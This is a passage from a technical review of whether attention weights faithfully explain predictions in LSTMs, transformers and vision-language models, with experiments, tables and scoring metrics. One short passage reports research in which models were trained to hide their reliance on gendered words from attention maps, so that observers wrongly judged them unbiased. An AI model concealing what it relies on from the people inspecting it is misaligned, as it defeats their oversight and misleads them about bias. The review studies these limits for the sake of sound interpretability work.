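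The shuffling experiments give limited evidence about which words matter, because an LSTM's hidden state at one word can also contain information about earlier words. If the hidden state at "was" contains information about "waste", shifting attention weight from "waste" to "was" does not remove that information. The output can therefore stay the same even though "waste" determined it. To test whether "waste" matters, a researcher has to delete it from the LSTM's input.

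### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention a lower bar. They asked only whether the weight on a hidden state shows how much that hidden state matters to the output, whichever words its information came from. Their method was to set the weights of a group $R$ of hidden states to zero and rescale the others so that they again summed to 1:

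$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i} \quad \text{for } j \notin R$$

Without rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. Some models had a final attention layer over the sentences of a text, and others had a single attention layer over its words.

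Serrano and Smith first removed one hidden state at a time. In recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only 9 to 14 per cent of texts, though removing a random sentence changed it far less often. On Yahoo Answers, 8.7 per cent of decisions changed only when the sentence with the highest weight was removed, and 1.3 per cent changed only when the random one was. Most decisions stayed the same partly because of redundancy, since several sentences may each show that a question is about sport.

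To get around redundancy, they removed hidden states one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. A ranking that puts the most important states first should need few removals. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a random ranking and with two others, one by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight and one by the product of that gradient and the weight. In the two-class model above, the gradient of the score with respect to a weight is exactly $\theta \cdot h_t$, the factor that an attention map leaves out, and the product is the word's whole term in the sum.

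The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals than the random ranking to change a model's decision, but often needed more than the gradient ranking. Sixteen of the models had an LSTM-like or convolutional network before the attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half the texts. In all sixteen, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Recurrent models with attention over words often kept their decision until a large share of the hidden states had been removed, including many with tiny weights.

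The results depended heavily on how far information had spread before the attention layer. Decisions changed much sooner in word-level models whose hidden states covered only the two nearest words on either side, and sooner still in models with no context at all. Without context, attention ranked the hidden states about as well as the gradient or better. But those models were also less accurate. On Amazon reviews, the word-level model's accuracy was 50.2 per cent without context and 56.6 per cent with a recurrent network.

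Serrano and Smith's result is harder to dismiss than the shuffling result because it does not depend on linking hidden states to words. However, their test only checks whether the model's top choice changes. If removing a hidden state greatly reduced the model's confidence without changing its decision, the test would not detect the effect until other states were removed too.

### Whether a second explanation refutes the first

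Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their conclusions from altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component it learned together with everything else, and Jain and Wallace bypassed that component. They also picked new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so 179 weights combine into a single score. Many other combinations unsurprisingly give the same score, but a trained model might not produce any of them.

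Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Attention may offer one explanation without being the only possible one. For example, if a review contains both "dull" and "waste", a model may have relied on "dull" even though it could have relied on "waste" instead.

This reply works when both sets of weights pick out real evidence. It does not apply to "was", which carries no information about a film, or to the hidden-state example, where the output barely depends on which state gets the weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that exclusivity is a reasonable requirement if an explanation has to show what the prediction depended on, but they see no reason to require it if the explanation only has to be plausible. Inferring shared information from similar attention requires the stricter kind of explanation.

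They proposed four tests of their own, all on two-class tasks. The simplest replaces the learned weights with equal ones. Another freezes a model's attention weights and gives them to a simple network, which sees each word without context and must use those weights to classify the text. If the weights mark useful words, the simple network should do well. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, at most 1. "Adversary" refers to a model trained to have unusual weights.

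| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
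| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

With equal attention weights, the LSTM did only slightly worse on SST, and the drop was even smaller on two news datasets, where F1 fell by 0.004 and 0.008. Wiegreffe and Pinter left the news datasets out of their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a model does as well with equal weights, seeing no change after shuffling its learned weights shows only that the task was a poor test.

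Attention weights can be a poor guide to important inputs even when a model needs attention to perform well. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) found that an attention layer raised an LSTM's area under the ROC curve by around 0.1 when it predicted outcomes such as death or readmission from hospital notes. But the attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients, at 0.24 to 0.49. Replacing them after training with weights based on each word's score in a simple linear model lowered the area only from 0.83 to 0.80 for predicting death within a year.

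In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights varied by chance. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied widely for notes without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for such notes are less remarkable.

The fourth test was to train a whole model, the adversary, to copy the original model's outputs with different weights. For each text, it minimised

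$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original, KL another measure of distance between sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries that classified about as well as the original at an average JSD of 0.4 to 0.5. Going further was costly on some datasets. The F1 score for diabetes fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646, but on IMDb it was still 0.905 at 0.615. So trained models can reach the same answers with clearly different weights, though less easily than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search suggested.

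As the last row of the table shows, the adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple network except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training gives weights that capture something real about which words matter. The numbers support this. However, the IMDb adversary scored 0.905, while the simple network using its weights scored only 0.700. The adversary must have got its information in a form that its weights did not reveal, presumably from the context stored in its hidden states. A model's accuracy therefore does not show that its attention map can be trusted. The frozen-weight test also measures whether words are useful to another network, which is not quite the same as whether the LSTM relied on them.

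Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversary experiment and found it hard to interpret. An adversary that has to copy the original model's outputs also copies its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore similar weights. If its weights differ, it is impossible to tell whether they are another good explanation or a bad one without knowing which explanations are good.

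Models can also be trained to produce misleading attention maps. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Pruthi and others, who trained models on data where gendered words predicted the answer and penalised attention to those words. The attention maps no longer highlighted the words, but the models still used them, and people who looked at the maps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased.

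### High weights on evidence against the answer

Even if a high weight did mark an important word, it would not show whether the word counted for or against the prediction. Attention weights are never negative, but a word's contribution $\theta \cdot h_t$ can be. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classifies the review as negative. An attention map can highlight both phrases without showing that "good service" counted against that classification.

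Liu and colleagues compute the leave-one-out score of the input with the largest attention weight. If the score is negative, the model became more confident without the input that was meant to explain its answer, and they count a violation. To reduce the risk that the change comes from the altered input looking odd to the model, they average the score over three ways of removing the input with the largest weight: cutting it out, setting its weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

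They ran the test on nine datasets covering text classification and questions about texts and images. In recurrent, convolutional and other older attention models, the input with the highest weight failed in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a randomly chosen input. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the failure rate to 7 per cent. In the transformers they tested, raw attention did barely better than chance, failing in 45 per cent of cases compared with 47 per cent.

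The gradient's sign accounts for only part of the improvement. On Yelp, Liu and colleagues found a violation rate of 31 per cent with raw attention, 16 per cent when they used only the gradient's sign, and 2 per cent with the full gradient. Standard erasure measures such as sufficiency missed these violations. They average over many inputs, which can hide an error about the highest-ranked one.

The test counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so 31 per cent does not mean that nearly a third of the maps are badly wrong. Evidence against an answer also matters, since deleting "good service" would change the output. But the map does not show how the model used that evidence. A person and a model might both attend to "good service", one taking it as praise and the other as sarcasm, and their maps would agree perfectly.

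### Measures of importance disagree with one another

Jain and Wallace's correlations count against attention only if gradients and leave-one-out are good measures of importance, and they said that neither is the ground truth. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) examined how well five newer measures agree with attention and with each other. LIME masks different words in many copies of a text and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values for those two inputs. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, and both are meant to approximate the same quantity.

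The table shows some of their average Kendall correlations, for an LSTM and for DistilBERT, a small transformer whose weights they combined across layers.

| Measures compared | LSTM, IMDb | LSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
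| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

For DistilBERT, only measures built on each other, such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, agreed even moderately. Attention agreed with DeepLIFT more than LIME did. If low agreement disqualified attention, it would also disqualify nearly every other measure. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of this work, points out that at most one of the methods could then be close to the ideal.

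In the first column, however, which covers an LSTM classifying film reviews, the other measures agree well with each other and less well with attention. Much of the dispute concerned this kind of model and task, and Jain and Wallace's comparison holds up here. They had reported a similar result in 2019, when gradients and leave-one-out correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, except on SNLI. Neely and colleagues' objection is strongest for transformers and for tasks with two texts.

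Kendall's $\tau$ is part of the problem because it counts every pair of words equally, including pairs that hardly matter. Suppose two measures agree on the two most important words in a ten-word sentence, and on their order, but rank the other eight at random. Only 17 of the 45 pairs include either of the top two words, so $\tau$ would average only 0.38. If the measures ranked the other eight in opposite orders, $\tau$ would be −0.24. Neely and colleagues show a real sentence in which nearly all the methods highlight "technically", yet the methods' average correlation is 0.01. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlation instead, which gives more influence to large values, and got 0.80 between an ordinary LSTM's attention and gradients on IMDb, but only 0.19 on pairs of Quora questions.

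Jain and Wallace had anticipated the objection about noise. They argued that unimportant words should lower every correlation, but the correlations were much higher for the network without context, and gradients agreed better with leave-one-out than with attention. Noise alone does not explain those differences, but because of it, a $\tau$ of 0.37 does not prove that attention picked the wrong top words.

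Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations fit their intuition about the task. This may help someone choose a useful display, but it cannot establish the second premise, because it brings back the human judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of tests of faithfulness. A researcher would be choosing the map because it resembles people, then citing that resemblance as evidence about the model.

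### What each side established

The critics established that a high attention weight in a recurrent text classifier is weak evidence that the model relied on that word. The strongest support comes from Serrano and Smith, who removed hidden states from trained models and found that gradients often identified the decisive ones sooner than attention weights did. Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights and showed only that the output often hardly depends on how a model distributes its attention over similar hidden states, not that the highlighted words were unimportant.

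Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that weights from ordinary training are not arbitrary, since they help a network that has no context find useful words. They also showed that results from altered weights mean little without a baseline, and that some of the datasets could not test whether attention explains predictions because the models did not need attention there. They did not show that the weights reveal what a particular prediction depended on, and they advise against treating the weights as the only faithful explanation.

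Both sets of findings depend on the model and the task. Attention marks important inputs better when each hidden state stays close to its own word or when a few words decide the answer. According to the survey by Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and others found that changing the weights harms performance much more when the model has to relate two texts, as in translation, than when it classifies a single text.

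## Attention in transformers: what the weights omit and when they control the output

The classifiers in the 2019 experiments had one attention layer and so produced one attention map per text, whereas a transformer produces many. The language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model used in several experiments below, has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,152 heads. Each head computes a new set of weights for every token, meaning a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image. To get a single map, researchers have to choose a layer, a head and a token, or average over them, and different choices can give very different maps.

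### Why a single map is hard to read

In an LSTM, the hidden state at "film" in the invented review could already carry information about "dull". A transformer also mixes information between words, and it does so in every layer. Each head averages values from several positions, and the layer adds the result to what each position already held. A second-layer head that puts most of its weight on "film" may therefore be collecting information about "dull".

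In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how well attention weights identify important words in a small six-layer model. They trained the model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They compared the attention weights, averaged over heads, with a leave-one-out measure of importance that blanks one word at a time. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. The last layer's weights were therefore a much worse guide to the important words than the first layer's.

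An attention map also leaves out the residual connection, which adds attention's output to the values already at a position. Even if every head at "film" put all its weight on "pretty", the position would still carry information about "film".

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of weight regardless of what they mean. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) averaged the weights assigned by the last token over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In all but the two bottom layers, the first token often received more than half of the total. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token gets a large weight because its key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, but it adds little to the average because its value is much shorter than other tokens' values.

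*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attention sinks keep positions from mixing too much. Because the weights have to sum to 1, a head can take less from other tokens only by putting more weight on the sink. If training texts always begin with a special start marker, the model uses the marker as its sink, and removing the marker removes the sink. If they don't always begin with one, the sink forms on whichever token comes first.

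*BOS Summary* (2026) describes research that found sinks in images too, on patches with little information, so high attention to a blank wall need not mean that the wall mattered. It also cites a recent argument that sinks hold global information that influences the output. Deleting a sink does not show whether it holds such information, because the deletion disrupts a model even if the sink has no content. If the first token has 0.6 of the weight, removing it multiplies every other weight by 2.5. Removing the word "film" from the invented review had the same effect on a smaller scale.

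### Weighting the values

A head's output depends on the values as well as the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring both. They write the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad \text{contribution of } j = \lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of input $j$ after the head's last transformation, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Three invented inputs show how much difference this makes:

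| Input | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |

An attention map would highlight A, which contributes least, and make C look negligible, although C contributes more than three times as much as A.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a language model with 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on full stops, commas and the markers that separate passages. The measure showed that these tokens contributed little because their value vectors were short. For the separating marker, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, while the weights hardly varied with word frequency. In a translation model, the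 combined measure showed more clearly than the weights alone which German word each English word came from.

The measure still does not account for direction. If the contributions of B and C point in exactly opposite directions, their sum has a length of only 0.10. A long vector may also push the output away from the model's answer, or in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Value-weighting corrects the account of what one head collects without showing how the model uses that information.

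### Tracing attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema tackled the mixing problem instead. They treat the network as a graph with one node for each token at each layer, and use the attention weights to trace each position back to the input words. To allow for the residual connection, they first replace each layer's matrix of weights $W$ with

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

where $I$, the identity matrix, stands for each position's link to itself. Take a small invented network with two words and two layers:

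| Position | Raw weight on "dull" | Raw weight on "film" | Corrected, "dull" | Corrected, "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "film", layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "film", layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The raw map from layer 2 gives "dull" a weight of only 0.2. But there are two paths from "film" in layer 2 back to the input word "dull", one through each position in layer 1. Attention rollout multiplies the corrected weights along each path and adds up the paths:

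$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.45$$

The input word "film" gets the remaining 0.55. Most of the share for "dull" comes through the position of "film", which the raw layer 2 map does not show.

Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from the top to each input word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The two paths to "dull" carry 0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 0.5, and the two to "film" carry 0.1 and 0.6, for a total of 0.7. These totals need not sum to 1. In deeper networks several paths can share a pipe, so adding their capacities no longer works and the calculation requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

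In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with importance from 0.29 to 0.71, and flow raised it to 0.70, both barely better than raw attention from the first layer. The methods improved the correlation much less for DistilBERT, the small transformer, when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. Correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also notes that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, not with other ways of assigning relevance.

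Both methods depend on strong assumptions. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is a convention, and without it rollout would give "dull" 0.80 in the example instead of 0.45. Both methods also ignore the values, so they would give input A 60 per cent of the credit in the earlier table. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the results favour early tokens in models that write text from left to right, as current language models do, unless researchers correct for this. The bias arises because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse.

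The methods also don't separate helpful words from misleading ones. In a sentence where the subject was "article" and the distracting noun was "systems", both methods gave high weights to both nouns, although the model correctly chose the singular.

### Heads whose attention redirects the answer

These problems make it hard to infer from an attention map what information a model uses, but some attention can still control the output. Gandikota and Bau (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *Gaze Heads*. They looked for attention heads that follow whatever part of an image Qwen3-VL-8B is describing. They used comic strips with six panels side by side so that it was clear which region each answer should come from.

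To find the heads, they asked the model what was happening in each panel in turn and recorded the weights at the last token of the prompt. They scored each head by

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is the total weight the head puts on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. A head that puts half its weight on the right panel every time scores 0.5. One that spreads 0.6 of its weight evenly over the panels, whatever the question, scores 0.1. Gandikota and Bau kept the 100 heads with the highest scores, most of them in layers 20 to 28. When the model then described a whole strip unprompted by panel questions, the weights of these heads moved from panel to panel in step with the text.

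That was still only a correlation, so they changed the attention weights. Before the softmax, they added a very large number to these heads' scores for the tokens of one panel and subtracted it from the scores for the other panels. They then asked the model for the main event in the strip. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel the answer described. Incoherent answers counted as failures. The table gives results for 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn.

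| Heads redirected | Answers that described the chosen panel (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1 |
| 100 heads with unusually high attention to the image | 69.0 |
| 100 heads with spatially concentrated attention | 60.2 |
| 100 random other heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6 |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9 |
| Chance | 16.7 |

Redirecting all the heads produced nonsense, which is unsurprising because such a large boost to one panel also removes nearly all the weight a head would otherwise put on the text. Redirecting fewer gaze heads gave partial control, at 36 per cent with five heads and 45.3 per cent with ten, and control declined again beyond 100 heads. The boost did not have to be extreme, since adding and subtracting 10 gave a rate of 79.8 per cent, but adding and subtracting 1 gave only 33.2 per cent.

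Gandikota and Bau also switched panels every 50 tokens while the model was writing. The model finished describing one panel and moved on to the next, while still numbering its paragraphs 1, 2, 3. When the researchers pointed the same heads at one object in an ordinary photo, the model named it in 76.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.9 per cent for random heads.

Not every model has such heads. The next table gives the best result for each of several models, with the number of redirected heads chosen separately for each model.

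| Model | Gaze heads (%) | Random heads (%) | Image encoder trained with the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7 | 13.0 | Yes |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2 | 0.0 | Yes |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7 | 31.0 | Yes |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0 | 13.8 | No |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3 | 26.7 | No |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3 | 0.0 | No |

Gandikota and Bau suspect that gaze heads form only if the image encoder, which turns an image into tokens, is trained together with the language model. They present this as a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways, such as image resolution.

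The random-head control is the weak point. When Gandikota and Bau drew the random heads from all those with gaze scores below the median, these heads redirected 38.6 per cent of answers instead of 14.6. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) object that a single random set is weak evidence because results vary so much between sets. They tested the same model on multiple-choice questions about grids of four photos. Their steering score was the probability of the correct letter when they directed the heads to the correct photo, minus its probability when they directed them to a wrong one. Random sets from the same layers as the selected heads scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Heads found with Gandikota and Bau's method on comics scored −0.003. Kadir and Sonntag selected 12 sets using variants of two published methods, and none did reliably better than random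 sets.

The result on comic strips, where the gap between gaze heads and either random control was large, still stands despite this finding. The two tests used different images and ways of reading the answer, and a small trial by Kadir and Sonntag suggested that some selected sets do stand out when the steering is weaker. But the finding casts doubt on the claim that gaze heads are especially able to direct answers in general. On 11 other pointing tasks, random heads from the same layers had 73 per cent of the effect of gaze heads.

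### A redistribution that changed little

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) got a very different result with text. They suspected that function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, help language models carry context across a sentence, in which case more attention to these tokens should help the models use context. They added a fixed number, at most 2, to the attention scores of all such tokens in every head of every layer, and measured how much the models' use of context degraded with distance.

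At the strongest setting, mean attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in the model OPT-1.3B, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Dangal and Shakya report these changes as increases of 16 and 24 per cent, which are relative to a small starting weight and are not shares of all attention.

The models hardly benefited. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.53 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points, though this result rests on only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of the information their positions hold, not because of how much attention they receive. As evidence, they report that inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries damaged predictions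 less than inserting random content words. But the random words also went into random places, so position may explain part of the difference.

The null result is weaker than it looks, because Dangal and Shakya's only check that attention had moved was at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. In their main comparison, the model whose attention fell faster with distance also recalled facts less well, although they argue that the two don't go together. At 80 tokens, mean attention had fallen by 90 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B and by 82 per cent in OPT-1.3B. LLaMA picked the right name over three distractors in 58.5 per cent of trials, and OPT did so in 84.0 per cent.

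### Why both results can hold

Shuffling an LSTM's attention weights often changed its output little because its hidden states were similar. A transformer head's output also changes substantially only if much of the weight moves between inputs with different values. Moving 0.8 of the weight from a value of −1 to +1 changes the weighted average by 1.6, while moving 0.002 of it from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the average by 0.0002. A change in the head's output affects the model's output only if later layers use it.

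Gandikota and Bau moved nearly all the weight of selected heads between panels showing different scenes, while Dangal and Shakya moved a little weight in every head towards common words. If their models handle these words the way BERT does, the value vectors there are short, so extra weight adds little to a head's output. Dangal and Shakya's strongest boost was 2, and even the gaze heads gave only partial control at a strength of 1. Changing every head is also a poor way to test whether some of them matter, because it disturbs heads that have other functions.

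The studies also tested for different outcomes. Dangal and Shakya looked for better use of context, whereas an answer can be redirected from one panel to another without getting better. If training had already set the weights well, pushing them in one direction would be more likely to harm than help, even in heads that the model depends on. Dangal and Shakya's result is evidence against treating average attention as a measure of importance, but the attention of some heads could still matter.

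### Which heads show what a model uses

Steering shows what happens when someone forces attention onto a region. To find out whether a model normally gets its information through certain heads, researchers have to block them. Kadir and Sonntag did this with grids of four photos and a question that only one of the photos could answer. They hid that photo from 100 heads, then hid one of the other photos from the same heads instead, and compared the model's probability of answering correctly in the two cases. Any general damage from blocking attention affects both cases, so it cancels out. Greying out the relevant photo itself, so that no head could use it, gave a difference of 0.716, the most that blocking could achieve.

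The result depended on how they had found the heads. They ranked heads by attention to the correct panel of a comic strip, reading the weights either at the last token of the prompt, as Gandikota and Bau did, or at the words of the question. The question was about either what was happening in a numbered panel or where a named object was.

| Weights read at | Question used to find the heads | Effect of hiding the relevant photo |
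|---|---|---|
| Last token | Numbered panel | 0.004 |
| Last token | Named object | 0.005 |
| Question words | Numbered panel | 0.194 |
| Question words | Named object | 0.381 |

Random sets of heads from the same layers had an average effect within 0.002 of zero. In a related test with single photos, blocking the most effective kind of heads only at the question and the answer options did as much damage as blocking them everywhere, while blocking them only at the last token did none. Apparently the image information first reaches the positions of the question words, and the last token gets it from there. An attention map taken at the last token can therefore highlight the right region even though the model does not need those weights. The 100 heads that attend most to the image were not needed either (effect −0.002).

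A result near zero does not prove that a model ignores a set of heads, because heads can duplicate each other's work, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out. Gaze heads may be redundant in this way. The evidence supports the claim that they can steer the answer on some tasks, but not the stronger claim that the model relies on them.

Other experiments favour choosing heads by their effect on the output. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight heads in a language model by removing heads and measuring the effect on artificial prompts. Removing those eight lowered accuracy on a task in ordinary language by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight from the same layers. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, estimate how much blocking a head's attention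 to the image would lower the score of each word in a caption. For the word "sheep" in one caption, the method selected 71 of 1,024 heads. Across six vision-language models, blocking the selected heads affected the target word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria.

Their maps also show that the choice of word matters when comparing a model's attention with a person's. When a model wrote "a" before "horse", the map for "a" already highlighted the horse. Comparing that map with where a person looks while saying "a" could suggest a mismatch, although the model and the person might both be preparing the next word.

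Researchers can sometimes test whether a model needs the highlighted region by masking it. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a vision-language model with a component trained to locate relevant parts of an image. Masking the regions with the most attention from that component cut accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7, so the map did mark information that this model needed. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues found in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (2026) that masking the top 30 per cent of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points in three more ordinary models. However, the correlation between how sharply attention concentrated on a region and whether the answer was right was only 0.001.

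A model can need an image region without using it well. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that vision-language models often attend to the right evidence in their deep layers and still answer wrongly. Highlighting that evidence in the input improved the answers, which suggests that the models were failing to use evidence they had already located.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best candidates for a map of what the model uses are the heads that Kadir and Sonntag found by reading the weights at the question words, provided they are used as a group and on similar tasks. Hiding the relevant photo from the best set of these heads had 53 per cent of the effect of greying out the photo. No such evidence supports using an average over all heads, or a head chosen because its map best matches people's. To use a map as evidence that a model recognises tennis by the racket, a researcher would hide the racket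 from the chosen heads, then hide an equally large patch elsewhere, and repeat both steps with many random sets of heads from the same layers. If the map is right, hiding the racket from the chosen heads should worsen the answer most.

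## Scoring the agreement between human and model attention

Researchers usually summarize the agreement between an attention map from people and one from a model as a single score. The third premise is that a high score reflects how people and the model treated the particular photo or text. But it could also come from habits that would produce nearly the same score on any input. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to know what affects the score and how well much simpler maps would have done.

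### What the common scores measure

Divide an image into $n$ regions, and let $h_i$ and $m_i$ be the shares of human and model attention on region $i$, with averages $\bar h$ and $\bar m$. The most familiar score is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the regions instead of their shares. Both run from −1 to 1. Two other common scores are normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

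$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N} \frac{m(x_f) - \bar m}{\sigma_m}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_i h_i \ln\frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

NSS is the average value of the model's map at the $N$ points $x_f$ that people fixated, measured in standard deviations ($\sigma_m$) above the map's mean. KL divergence is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. It grows fastest when the model gives almost no attention to a place where people looked a lot. Histogram intersection adds up the smaller of the human and model shares of attention in each region, so identical maps score 1. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model's map has a higher value at a point where people looked than at a comparison point.

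Suppose people's attention to four regions is (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). One model has a nearly flat map, (0.2503, 0.2501, 0.2499, 0.2497). Another has a sharp map, (0.35, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05). Like people, the second model puts 80 per cent of its attention on the first two regions, but it favours the second region over the first. The comparison points for the AUC come equally from all four regions.

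| Score | Nearly flat map | Sharp map | Exact copy of the human map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Pearson | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| NSS | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Histogram intersection | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| KL (lower is better) | 0.244 | 0.057 | 0 |

The flat map has a perfect Spearman correlation because its four values are in the same order as people's, even though they differ from one another only in the fourth decimal place. A network with these weights would compute nearly a plain average of the four regions, so it would hardly select among them. Pearson correlation and NSS don't reflect this flatness either, because both rescale the map before comparing it. Only histogram intersection and KL divergence give the sharp map a better score.

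These scores mostly come from research on programs that predict where people look. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, analyse eight of the scores and recommend KL divergence for maps meant as probabilities. For benchmarks that expect a program to capture people's viewing habits, they recommend NSS or Pearson correlation. Rewarding these habits makes sense if the aim is to predict gaze, since a habit of looking at the centre is part of how people look. It is a drawback when researchers use the same scores to argue that a model and a person use the same information from a particular photo.

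The choice of score can also change which model's attention looks most human. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) had four models predict where people would look in 33 photos. Gemini Pro did best on Pearson correlation (0.57), NSS (1.13) and AUC (0.84). But it did worst on KL divergence (2.75), where the older GPT-4o did best (1.77).

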